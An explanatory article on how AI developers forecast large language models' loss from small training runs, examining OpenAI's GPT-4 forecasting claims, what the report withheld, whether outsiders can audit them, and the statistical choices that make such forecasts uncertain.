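# Developers' claims to have predicted frontier AI performance from small training runs, and whether outsiders can check them

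## What it means to predict a large model from small ones

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it by adjusting the numbers in a network, called parameters, to improve its predictions on a large body of text. For the biggest models, this costs so much that no company can do it several times and keep the best result. Developers therefore train a series of smaller, much cheaper models first, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the size they plan to build. Some have then announced that the finished model performed close to their prediction.

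OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known claim of this kind. It states that the company accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI supported this with two graphs, one showing how well the models predicted program code and the other how well they solved programming problems. It did not publish the small training runs, the constants of the fitted formulas or the recorded predictions.

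### Compute, loss and held-out data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or six in total. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, this rule gives an estimate of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP from a fuller count.

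Loss is the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts the next token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and complete certainty in the right token gives zero, so lower loss is better. OpenAI now prefers to call this quantity log-perplexity. A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test text and how it was split into tokens, since with longer tokens the model makes fewer but harder guesses. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their fitted constants depend on such choices and have no fundamental meaning.

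A model can score well on text it has already seen by partly memorising it, so developers measure loss on held-out data, meaning text they keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues held out about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss instead, because their models never saw the same text twice and each new passage was in effect a fresh test. OpenAI's held-out text for GPT-4 came from its own internal codebase. This was a sensible way to keep the test text out of training, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they do not have that text.

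### The power law

When developers plot loss against compute for a family of models built in the same way, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve that flattens as it goes. Kaplan and colleagues described it with a power law, a formula in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics and used a version with an added constant:

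L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove, because even a perfect predictor would sometimes guess the next word wrong. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. A fitted formula of this sort is called a scaling law.

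Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 3.00, of which 1.00 is irreducible, and the exponent is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible part by about 0.89. Both loss figures are invented. The exponent is about the size Kaplan and colleagues found for language, though they fitted theirs to the whole loss, without an irreducible part.

| Compute, relative to the small run | Reducible loss | Total loss |
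|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 2.26 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.22 and the fourth by only 0.15. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives a formula in which halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is about a million times as much at this exponent. The curve is useful for forecasting because it is regular. If one subtracts the floor from the loss and plots the result against compute on logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

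The floor of that line calls for care because nobody can look up its value. Developers have to infer it from the bend in the curve. Henighan and colleagues wrote that even the largest language models of 2020 did not allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language (how unpredictable text inherently is). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, still described the floor for the company's own test data as unknown.

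The formula is also only a summary of observations, so it isn't guaranteed to hold beyond them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Zhao and Ren likewise limit an exponent to the family of models and the range of compute that produced it, and warn that changing the training data or the optimisation method can change the curve. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the large model will be the same kind of model as the small ones and trained in the same way. How much the prediction relies on that assumption depends partly on the extrapolation factor, which is the large model's compute divided by that of the largest small run in the fit. For GPT-4 the factor was at least a thousand.

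### What a forecast is for

Developers predict a large model's performance from small runs because a single large run takes so much computing power. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, leaving fewer for serving users and running experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it is typically feasible to train large models only once.

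A developer in that position has to choose the settings in advance, including the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes extrapolation from smaller runs as a common way to choose them. OpenAI said it took this approach with GPT-4 because extensive tuning of the full-sized model was not feasible.

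Getting the law wrong can be expensive. From their fits, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold larger compute budget to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a large range of tasks. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right, several companies had already spent very large budgets on models that were too big for the amount of text used to train them.

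A forecast also helps a developer notice a faulty run. The loss of a badly configured model usually still falls during training, and if nobody has trained a model of that size before, the developer has no earlier result to compare it with. OpenAI wrote that it tested its predictions against the final GPT-4 run to increase confidence in its training. A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the loss is well above the forecast, either something went wrong in training or the trend from the small runs doesn't extend to that size, and the developer can't tell which from the loss alone.

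OpenAI argued in the GPT-4 report that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. A forecast of loss is of limited use for this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI stressed that it had not been at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which levels of loss. A company that wants to know whether its next model will be able to break into computer systems needs a benchmark prediction, meaning a forecast of a test score, which is a separate task with its own difficulties.

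### Auditable, false and unreplicated

A developer can use a forecast to choose settings, catch faults and plan safety tests without showing it to anyone. But once the developer publicly cites the forecast as evidence that it understands what it is building, readers need some way to tell a good forecast from a poor one.

A claim is auditable if, were it false, an outsider could discover that from material available to them. Whether a claim is auditable doesn't depend on whether it is true. Someone may eventually expose a false claim if it is auditable, but only the developer is in a position to know that an unauditable claim is true.

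A claim is unreplicated if nobody has yet repeated the work behind it, although perhaps somebody could. The estimates in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs were unreplicated for two years. Outsiders could still challenge them, at least in part, because Hoffmann and colleagues had published the estimated constants, the fitting procedure and plots of the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers partly reconstructed the data and disputed the confidence intervals, the ranges of uncertainty given for the estimates.

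If outsiders have the material to check a claim, and several competent people have tried to refute it and failed, their failure is evidence for the claim. Without that material, the claim would probably go unrefuted for years whether it was true or false, so the absence of criticism is not evidence for it.

Whether a claim can be audited also depends on who is checking it. An inspector working under a confidentiality agreement with the company may be able to check a claim that the public cannot, and the public must then rely on the inspector. An audit does not require repeating the expensive run. For a forecast of loss, it may be enough to have the results of the small runs, the dated forecast, and a way to measure the finished model. *About Delphi*, from Marin's open-model project, describes a more open suite that includes a recipe, a series of models trained from it, and a scaling law that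 uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

### Fixed beforehand, accurate, reliable

A developer who writes "we predicted our model's performance" may mean that the forecast was fixed before the outcome was known, that it was accurate, or that the method is reliable in general, and often means all three. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and outsiders may be able to check one but not another.

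Timing matters because fitting a curve involves many decisions, including which small runs to count, which test text to use, and what form the equation takes. An analyst who already knows the answer can drift towards choices that reproduce it, even in good faith. Registering a prediction, which means recording it in fixed form before the outcome, removes that freedom. OpenAI wrote that it had registered its predictions of GPT-4's programming scores before training finished. Marin likewise calls the forecast for its largest Delphi model pre-registered. But a registration is useful to outsiders only if the record and its date are public. Otherwise, they have to trust the developer about the registration as well as the result.

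A forecast's accuracy is the difference between the predicted loss and the actual loss. Marin reports that its forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, at an extrapolation factor of 300. *Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics study, fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then trained five further models, whose losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. OpenAI said it predicted GPT-4's loss with "high accuracy" and showed the match on a graph.

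Percentages of this kind look more impressive than they are because the curve is so flat. In the last row of the table above, an error of 1% equals the gain from about 1.4 times the compute. A forecast that missed by that much would still be useful, but the developer could also have overlooked a fault that wasted a good part of the run.

The claim that a method predicts reliably is the strongest of these claims and the hardest to support. It covers models that nobody has trained yet, so one success does not establish it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how much can depend on details that a finished graph would not reveal. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they could see no law, and with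 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Lourie and colleagues find this fairly hopeful, because they think careless tuning led other researchers to decide that very small models are no guide to large ones. They still caution that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and Zhao and Ren show that a forecast becomes more uncertain the further it is from the fitted runs. A developer's claim is hard to judge because the same formula produced both the failures and the success in these experiments. A graph with one large model on the line does not show how much tuning went into the small runs, or how many earlier attempts missed.

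## What the GPT-4 report claimed and what it withheld

OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in March 2023, about seven months after it learned how its forecasts had turned out. According to the system card included in the report, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That date probably refers to the end of next-token prediction, before tuning. The section on forecasting, "Predictable Scaling", takes up about two of the document's roughly one hundred pages.

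### A forecast of loss and a forecast of test results

OpenAI makes two separate claims in that section, which readers often treat as one. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on text from its internal codebase, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. HumanEval is a public set of 164 programming problems. For each problem, a model reads a short description and writes a Python function, which a program then runs to check its outputs. The pass rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that give the right outputs.

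The extrapolation factor was therefore at least 10,000 for loss and at least 1,000 for HumanEval. A likely reason for the difference is that the smallest models cannot help forecast a pass rate. Even a tiny model has a measurable loss, but it may fail a programming problem thousands of times in a row, which leaves no measured pass rate to extrapolate from. OpenAI notes that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate.

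In the abstract, OpenAI says only that it predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Readers of the abstract alone will underestimate how far OpenAI extended the loss curve, and won't learn that the forecast of abilities covered part of a single test, HumanEval. In the conclusion, OpenAI makes its forecasts sound broader than they were, claiming "accurate predictions on the loss and capabilities of GPT-4" without "some" or any mention of HumanEval. The report contains GPT-4's results on dozens of exams and benchmarks, but OpenAI describes an advance forecast only for HumanEval.

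Anyone trying to reconstruct the work also has to interpret OpenAI's wording. OpenAI wrote that the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. It must have meant that none used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, because the accompanying graph includes runs far smaller than that, which the literal wording would rule out. How closely the small models resembled GPT-4 is less clear. OpenAI says in the section on forecasting that it trained them with "the same methodology", but in the introduction it says "in similar ways". The word "similar" could cover differences in the training text, the network's design or the settings, and OpenAI doesn't list any.

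### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI wrote that it made the loss forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results. This matters because loss usually falls smoothly during training, so someone who has watched a good part of a run can often guess fairly well where it will end, even without small models. The forecast is impressive only if the forecasters didn't use the run's early results, and the only evidence that they didn't is OpenAI's statement.

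OpenAI wrote that it "registered" its HumanEval predictions before training was complete, using only information available before training began. Those two points were probably months apart, so OpenAI could have recorded the predictions in the last week of training, when it could already test unfinished versions of GPT-4 on the same problems. The delay is harmless if the forecasters used only the earlier information, but if they recorded the predictions late, readers have to trust that they did so.

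OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the predictions, in what form, or who could see them. The record could be anything from a message in a company chat to a document filed with an outside party. The co-leads for capability prediction named in the list of contributors presumably know. OpenAI says it made the loss forecast early but doesn't claim to have registered it.

### Which programming problems counted

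OpenAI left the 15 hardest HumanEval problems out of its forecast for GPT-4 and split the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. It judged difficulty by how well the smaller models did. This was a sensible precaution, because sorting the problems by GPT-4's own performance would have let OpenAI pick groups that fitted the forecast after seeing the results.

The report graphs only one of the groups, the third easiest, which contains 23 problems, or 14% of HumanEval. OpenAI says it chose this group because it could accurately estimate the pass rates of several smaller models on these problems. That is a reasonable ground, since an estimate based on one success in thousands of attempts would be very noisy, but it means that the public has seen the method's results only on problems that suited it.

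OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five groups did "almost as well", and that the main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gave no figures for any of the five, so readers can't tell how much the miss matters. It may have been small, such as a 97% pass rate against a forecast of 99%, since a strong model should solve nearly all easy problems, but it may also have been much larger. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the miss, which nobody outside the company could have discovered.

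The 15 problems that OpenAI left out are 9% of the test. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, which would rule out problems that were too hard for the small models. The method therefore extends a trend in something small models can already do occasionally, which seriously limits the forecast's use for safety. OpenAI's stated purpose was to know a model's capabilities before training it, but the abilities most likely to cause concern are those that smaller models lack entirely.

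OpenAI also forecast an unfamiliar quantity, the average of the logarithms of the pass rates in a group of problems. OpenAI reports GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score as 67% but doesn't say that it predicted that score.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

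The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the stakes. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he wins. His decision was still bad, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that it was right. In the examples before the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can easily learn, wrongly, to judge by the outcome.

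OpenAI's graph of the results shows accuracy for five of its models. The earlier models tend to do worse as they get larger, but GPT-4 gets almost every question right. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. OpenAI does not say whether anyone at the company made such a forecast. A successful forecast on 23 programming problems is therefore weak evidence that other abilities can be predicted. OpenAI chose to forecast a quantity that had improved steadily in its small models, and the same approach would have failed on a task where the trend was about to reverse.

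### The two graphs

The loss graph is titled "OpenAI codebase next word prediction". Its vertical axis shows loss in bits per word, from 1 to 6. One bit equals 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm units used for most loss figures. The horizontal axis shows training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4 is at 1, and the lowest label is one ten-billionth. A dotted line shows the scaling law that OpenAI fitted to the small models, and the point for GPT-4 appears to lie on it.

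It is unclear what OpenAI means by "word". OpenAI describes the data as code tokens in the caption, so it may have used "word" loosely to mean "token", but it doesn't say so. Until this is settled, outsiders can't compare the figures with those of any other model.

The graph's scale also makes the forecast's accuracy hard to judge. GPT-4's point lies below 2 bits, so a 1% error would be at most 0.02 bits, or one 250th of the height of the axis. That is too small to see, though it could still matter on such a flat curve. If the points are genuine, the graph is good evidence that OpenAI didn't miss by a large margin, but it can't show whether the forecast was as close as the 0.2% that Marin reports for its open Delphi model.

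The HumanEval graph is titled "Capability prediction on 23 coding problems", and its horizontal axis starts at a millionth of GPT-4's compute. The vertical axis shows the negative of the mean log pass rate, from 0 to 5, so lower is better here too. At 0, every answer passes. If the logarithms are natural, 1 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 37% and 5 to less than 1%. GPT-4's point again lies close to the dotted line.

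OpenAI doesn't state how many small runs it used for either fit. Readers can count the dots on the graphs, but the dots are unlabeled, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it plotted every run or excluded some as faulty. Neither line has an uncertainty band, so readers can't tell from the graphs how much error OpenAI expected. An error of 1% would fall within a forecast that allowed for 10%, but outside one that allowed for only 0.5%.

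### What an auditor would need

| Material | What OpenAI published | What an outsider cannot do without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training compute | A scale on which GPT-4 equals 1 | Work out the size of any of the runs |
| Size, data and settings of the small runs | A statement that the methodology was the same | Repeat the runs, or see how they differed from GPT-4 |
| Full list of small runs | Unlabelled dots | Tell whether OpenAI left any out |
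| Fitted constants | The form of the equation | Calculate the forecast |
| Error bars | None | Tell how large a miss would have counted as failure |
| Test text for the loss | A description of where it came from | Measure the loss of GPT-4 or any other model |
| Dated forecasts | Statements about when it made them | Confirm that they came before the results |

Outsiders can roughly estimate some of the missing figures. If the leaked hardware figures in Transformer's article are right and the chips ran at a third of their top speed, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run behind the loss forecast would then have used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the compute used to train Gopher. But this estimate relies on a leak, and it doesn't help with the rows of the table that matter most to the claim, such as a missing date, which nobody can estimate.

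### OpenAI's reasons

The GPT-4 report omits the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI said this was because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It also said it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies and planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI did not name these parties or say whether they would see the forecasts.

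The report's reasons for withholding details, competition and safety, are somewhat persuasive for the settings of the small runs and the fitted constants. A competitor could use these together to work out how much performance OpenAI was getting for its compute, and perhaps how to get the same. The safety concern would also apply to this information if OpenAI thought faster progress elsewhere was dangerous.

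OpenAI's reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the dated forecasts. The dotted lines in the report's graphs already show roughly what OpenAI predicted, so competitors would have learned little more from the exact values. They would also have learned little from the misses on the other five groups of programming problems, or from how wide an error OpenAI had expected. OpenAI could have released all of these while keeping the model's size and design secret, and it doesn't explain why it didn't.

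In May 2024, more than a year after the report, Stanford University researchers scored GPT-4 for their Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the model's scorecard, has zeros for disclosure of training compute, hardware, training time, data size and data sources. A compute figure correct to just one significant digit would have earned the point. For most of the zeros, the researchers quote the sentence in which OpenAI declined to give details. They gave credit for some disclosures, including that Microsoft Azure owned the hardware. The index did not cover forecasts, but it shows that OpenAI had still not disclosed the most basic facts about GPT-4's training.

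### The private codebase

OpenAI had a better scientific reason for withholding its test text than for its other omissions. Developers collect training text from so much of the web that almost any public document may be in it, sometimes in several copies. Larger models tend to memorise more, so if the test text were in the training data, the large model would gain most, which could distort the scaling law. Code that has never left the company is much less likely to be in the training data.

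OpenAI found that 25% of HumanEval, a public test, had ended up in GPT-4's training data. Leaving out the affected problems lowered the score only from 67% to just under 66%, but OpenAI had to run a separate check to find that out.

Because the codebase is secret, outsiders could not measure the loss on it even if they had complete access to GPT-4. They also cannot tell what kind of code it contains, how much of it resembles public code, or whether a scaling law that holds for it would hold for ordinary prose. OpenAI wrote that it chose the codebase because it was a convenient, large set of code that was not in the training data, and that it chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures. Those are good reasons for an engineer checking a training run, but a test meant to convince the public would need at least some text that the public could obtain.

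OpenAI still uses company code to measure loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set behind the company's 2026 loss figures as a fixed snapshot of that code. OpenAI has not said that it used the same text for the 2023 graph, so a match between the old and new figures for GPT-4 would be suggestive at most.

OpenAI can, however, let another organisation use its private test set without making it public. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft as saying that his company had measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman called this access "a special case". It lets one company with close ties to OpenAI compare its model with OpenAI's, but it doesn't give Microsoft or anyone else the small runs or the dated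 forecasts from GPT-4.

### The plan to register later forecasts

OpenAI ended its discussion of forecasting by saying that it planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It did not promise to publish these predictions. The plan went further than its work on GPT-4, when it recorded a forecast for only one programming test, at some point before training ended.

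OpenAI presented GPT-4o, released in 2024, as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price, not as a much larger model, so it is not a clear test of the plan. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the sources of the training text, images and sound and the filters OpenAI applied to them, but it contains no forecast of loss or of test scores.

GPT-4.5 is a better test because OpenAI (2025) described it in the system card as its largest language model and its next step in scaling up training on unlabelled data, the kind of training that scaling laws describe. The card's account of the training again includes no forecast. OpenAI did say that it ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training. Such tests can reveal an ability soon after it appears, but they can't inform the decision to start the run. Informing that decision was one reason OpenAI gave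 for forecasting in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and it warned in its part of the card that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety.

A registered forecast for GPT-4.5 would have been unusually informative, because many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The loss might have matched the forecast without the expected gain in abilities, which would be a problem with using loss to predict abilities, or it might have missed the forecast, which would be a problem with the scaling law. OpenAI eventually released the model's loss, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives as 0.876. Without a forecast to compare it with,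 outsiders can't use that figure to tell which happened.

OpenAI might not have counted GPT-5 as the next large run under the plan, because it used less compute than GPT-4.5 in this stage of training, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Transformer. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI reviewed its models since GPT-3.5 in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives measured losses for finished models but no forecasts that OpenAI had recorded before training them.

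OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on its test set reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This forecast is much less specific than the 2023 plan called for, and it can hardly turn out to be wrong because it names no ability and no test. OpenAI may still have registered narrower predictions privately for GPT-5 or Astra, since the plan never required it to publish them, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so or had abandoned the plan.

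## How a final loss is predicted, and how much the method leaves open

OpenAI withheld the constants behind its forecast of GPT-4's loss, but it did give the form of the equation:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

This is Henighan and colleagues' power law with a floor in different notation, with c as the irreducible loss and b as a negative exponent. OpenAI measured compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C equals 1 for GPT-4 itself. Because 1 raised to any power is 1, the forecast was a + c. Estimating a and c requires a series of decisions, and several of them can change the forecast by more than the error a developer would like to claim.

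### Choosing and training the small runs

A developer first has to decide what counts as a smaller model of the same kind. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose later editions cover newer models, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek prepared for DeepSeek LLM (2024) by doing small training runs at eight compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget, DeepSeek tried ten combinations of model size and amount of text. In this approach, called an IsoFLOP design, researchers hold compute fixed, vary the model size, and plot only the best result at each budget, because they want to forecast a large model whose size suits its amount of training text.

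Finding the best model size requires training some models that are clearly the wrong size. Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one of these, with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion tokens of training text, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla.

The developer then needs a rule for changing the settings with model size. A learning rate that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. If the rule is poor, the larger models in the family get worse settings than the smaller ones, and the curve flattens because of the settings rather than the compute. DeepSeek fitted formulas for this as well. According to these formulas, a run with 1,000 times the compute should process about ten times as much text between updates to the model's weights and use a learning rate about 0.4 times as high.

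*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the rule can matter. The team, at the chip company Cerebras, trained seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly with settings in line with earlier work. The losses scattered around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 0.66%. They then retrained the five smallest sizes with a method called µP, which adjusts the starting values and learning rates layer by layer so that settings tuned on a small model also work on larger ones. The scatter fell to 0.04%, which is suspiciously small because they estimate that runs differing only in their random seeds vary by around 0.35%. The five runs were probably lucky too, but it's still plausible that µP helped. OpenAI wrote that its own optimisation methods had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales" but didn't describe them. They may have included something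 similar to µP.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Reading several points off one long run is therefore a risky way to save money, because halfway through, the learning rate is still high and the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there. Marin's recipe for Delphi raises the learning rate over the first 10% of training and lowers it to zero over the last 20%. Dey and colleagues trained their seven models less consistently. They lowered the rate along a cosine curve for three of them, including the largest, even though they found that a straight line tended to work better. They also changed the largest model's batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) partway through training.

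Even counting compute involves a choice. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the Cerebras model with 2.7 billion parameters, but Dey and colleagues report 1.1 × 10²¹, which is 28% more. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their figure is only about 15% more than the rule gives. A miscount by the same factor at every size would not affect the prediction, because it would shift every point, including the large run, sideways by the same distance. But a miscount that shrinks as models grow would tilt the curve, and the resulting error would increase the further the curve is extrapolated.

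Finally, the developer must decide which runs to keep. *Predict before you train* reports training runs at 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. For each combination, it uses various learning rates and random seeds and keeps only the run with the lowest loss. Readers can judge that rule because it is public and applies to every combination. A developer who instead drops runs that "look wrong" may remove faulty runs, but may also remove evidence that the curve is the wrong shape. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how one should create a scaling law.

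### Fitting the curve

A computer then searches for the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the points, but someone has to define "closest". Adding up the squared misses gives a single bad run a lot of influence, while adding up their absolute sizes gives it less. A Huber objective squares small misses but gives large ones less weight than squaring would. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page of fits to Delphi runs, uses both the absolute and Huber objectives. Its first set of fits instead predicts where a run will end from the early part of the same run. OpenAI said it did not use early results from the GPT-4 run in its prediction for GPT-4.

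The prediction also depends on whether the developer fits the curve to the loss or to its logarithm. Using the logarithm gives a 1% error the same weight at every model size. Fitting the loss directly gives more weight to errors on the smallest models, because they have the highest losses, even though they are the furthest in size from the model the developer wants to predict.

Developers also have to choose the form of the equation. *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on an open Chinese and English model, compares two equations on the losses of DeepSeek LLM's versions with 7 and 67 billion parameters. For the larger version, the equation from the Chinchilla work gave a loss that was too low early in training and too high later. The MAP-Neo team's own equation fitted better, but the team had used the losses of both versions in the fit, so the comparison doesn't show which equation would have predicted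 those losses better.

How the developer treats the floor, c, usually affects a long-range forecast more than any other choice. The developer can leave c out, fix it at an assumed value, or fit it to the data along with a and b. OpenAI included a floor but didn't say whether it fixed or fitted the value.

### Two laws that fit the same runs

Suppose a developer has three small runs, the largest of which used a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute. The extrapolation factor is then 10,000, the minimum for OpenAI's loss forecast. Here are two invented laws that the developer might fit:

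- Law A: L = 1.0 + 0.2 × C^(−0.15)
- Law B: L = 0.8 + 0.301 × C^(−0.130)

| Compute (large run = 1) | Law A | Law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.24 | 3.25 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁵·⁵ | 2.34 | 2.36 | 1.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.80 | 1.80 | less than 0.1% |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.20 | 1.10 | 8% |

Law B has a lower floor but approaches it more slowly. These differences nearly cancel out over the range of the small runs, but not beyond it. The gap in the last row, between 1.20 and 1.10, represents a large difference in compute. If law A is correct, closing it means halving the reducible loss from 0.2 to 0.1, which takes about 100 times the compute at law A's exponent.

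The developer could end up with either law by chance. Suppose law A is true and the first and last runs match it exactly, but the middle run comes out 1% too high. An equation with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points, so the fitted curve reproduces the error and the forecast falls from 1.20 to 1.10. If the middle run comes out 1% too low, the forecast rises to 1.28. Errors of that size are realistic, given the 0.66% scatter among the first set of Cerebras models.

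Leaving out the floor makes the forecast much less sensitive to noise. Lourie and colleagues show that for a simple power law, the logarithm of the predicted loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses. For the three runs in the table, the weights are −1.5 for the smallest, 0.33 for the middle one and 2.17 for the largest. A 1% error in the middle run therefore moves the forecast by about 0.3%, and a 1% error in the largest moves it by about 2.2%. But the forecast can still be wrong. If law A is true, the best power law without a floor fits the small runs to within about 2%, which would look fine on a graph, yet it predicts a loss of 0.81, which is a third too low.

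More runs over a wider range of compute would help narrow the range of possible curves. Laws A and B differ by 7% at a ten-billionth of the large run's compute and by 4% at a hundredth, so a single good run at either point would probably rule out one of them. The scale on OpenAI's graph goes down to a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, and if its smallest runs were that small, they could have narrowed the range considerably. But small runs help only if such tiny models follow the same law as GPT-4. If they don't, including them biases the forecast while making it look more certain.

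### What "high accuracy" has to mean

OpenAI said its law predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy". If the large run in the example had ended at 1.20, a developer using law B could have said the same, because an error of 0.10 would be barely visible on a graph with the same scale as OpenAI's. "High accuracy" has a clear meaning only if the developer also reports the size of the error, the range of outcomes it expected, and what a simpler method would have predicted.

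Researchers differ widely in what they count as a small error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and tested on models of 60 to 600 million. The typical error on the larger models was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8% if the logarithm is natural, compared with 0.048 on the runs used in the fit. The paper concludes that the law "transfers cleanly" to larger models. Accurate prediction may have been harder here than for OpenAI, since the law also has to cover training that repeats the same text. Still, the typical error is about forty times the 0.2% that Marin reports for Delphi, and both teams present their results as a success.

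The expected range also depends on whether the developer fixes the floor or estimates it. In Zhao and Ren's illustration, which uses simulated small runs, the 90% band for the reducible loss widens steadily beyond the last run even with the floor fixed at a known value. They note that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty.

Standard statistical software will produce a range for the predicted loss, but it is usually too narrow. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated data resembling the runs of Pythia, an open series of models. Beyond the fitted compute range, the usual least-squares intervals contained the true loss less often than they should have. The formulas behind these intervals assume that the equation has the right shape and that the errors follow a bell curve, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that extrapolation systematically violates both.

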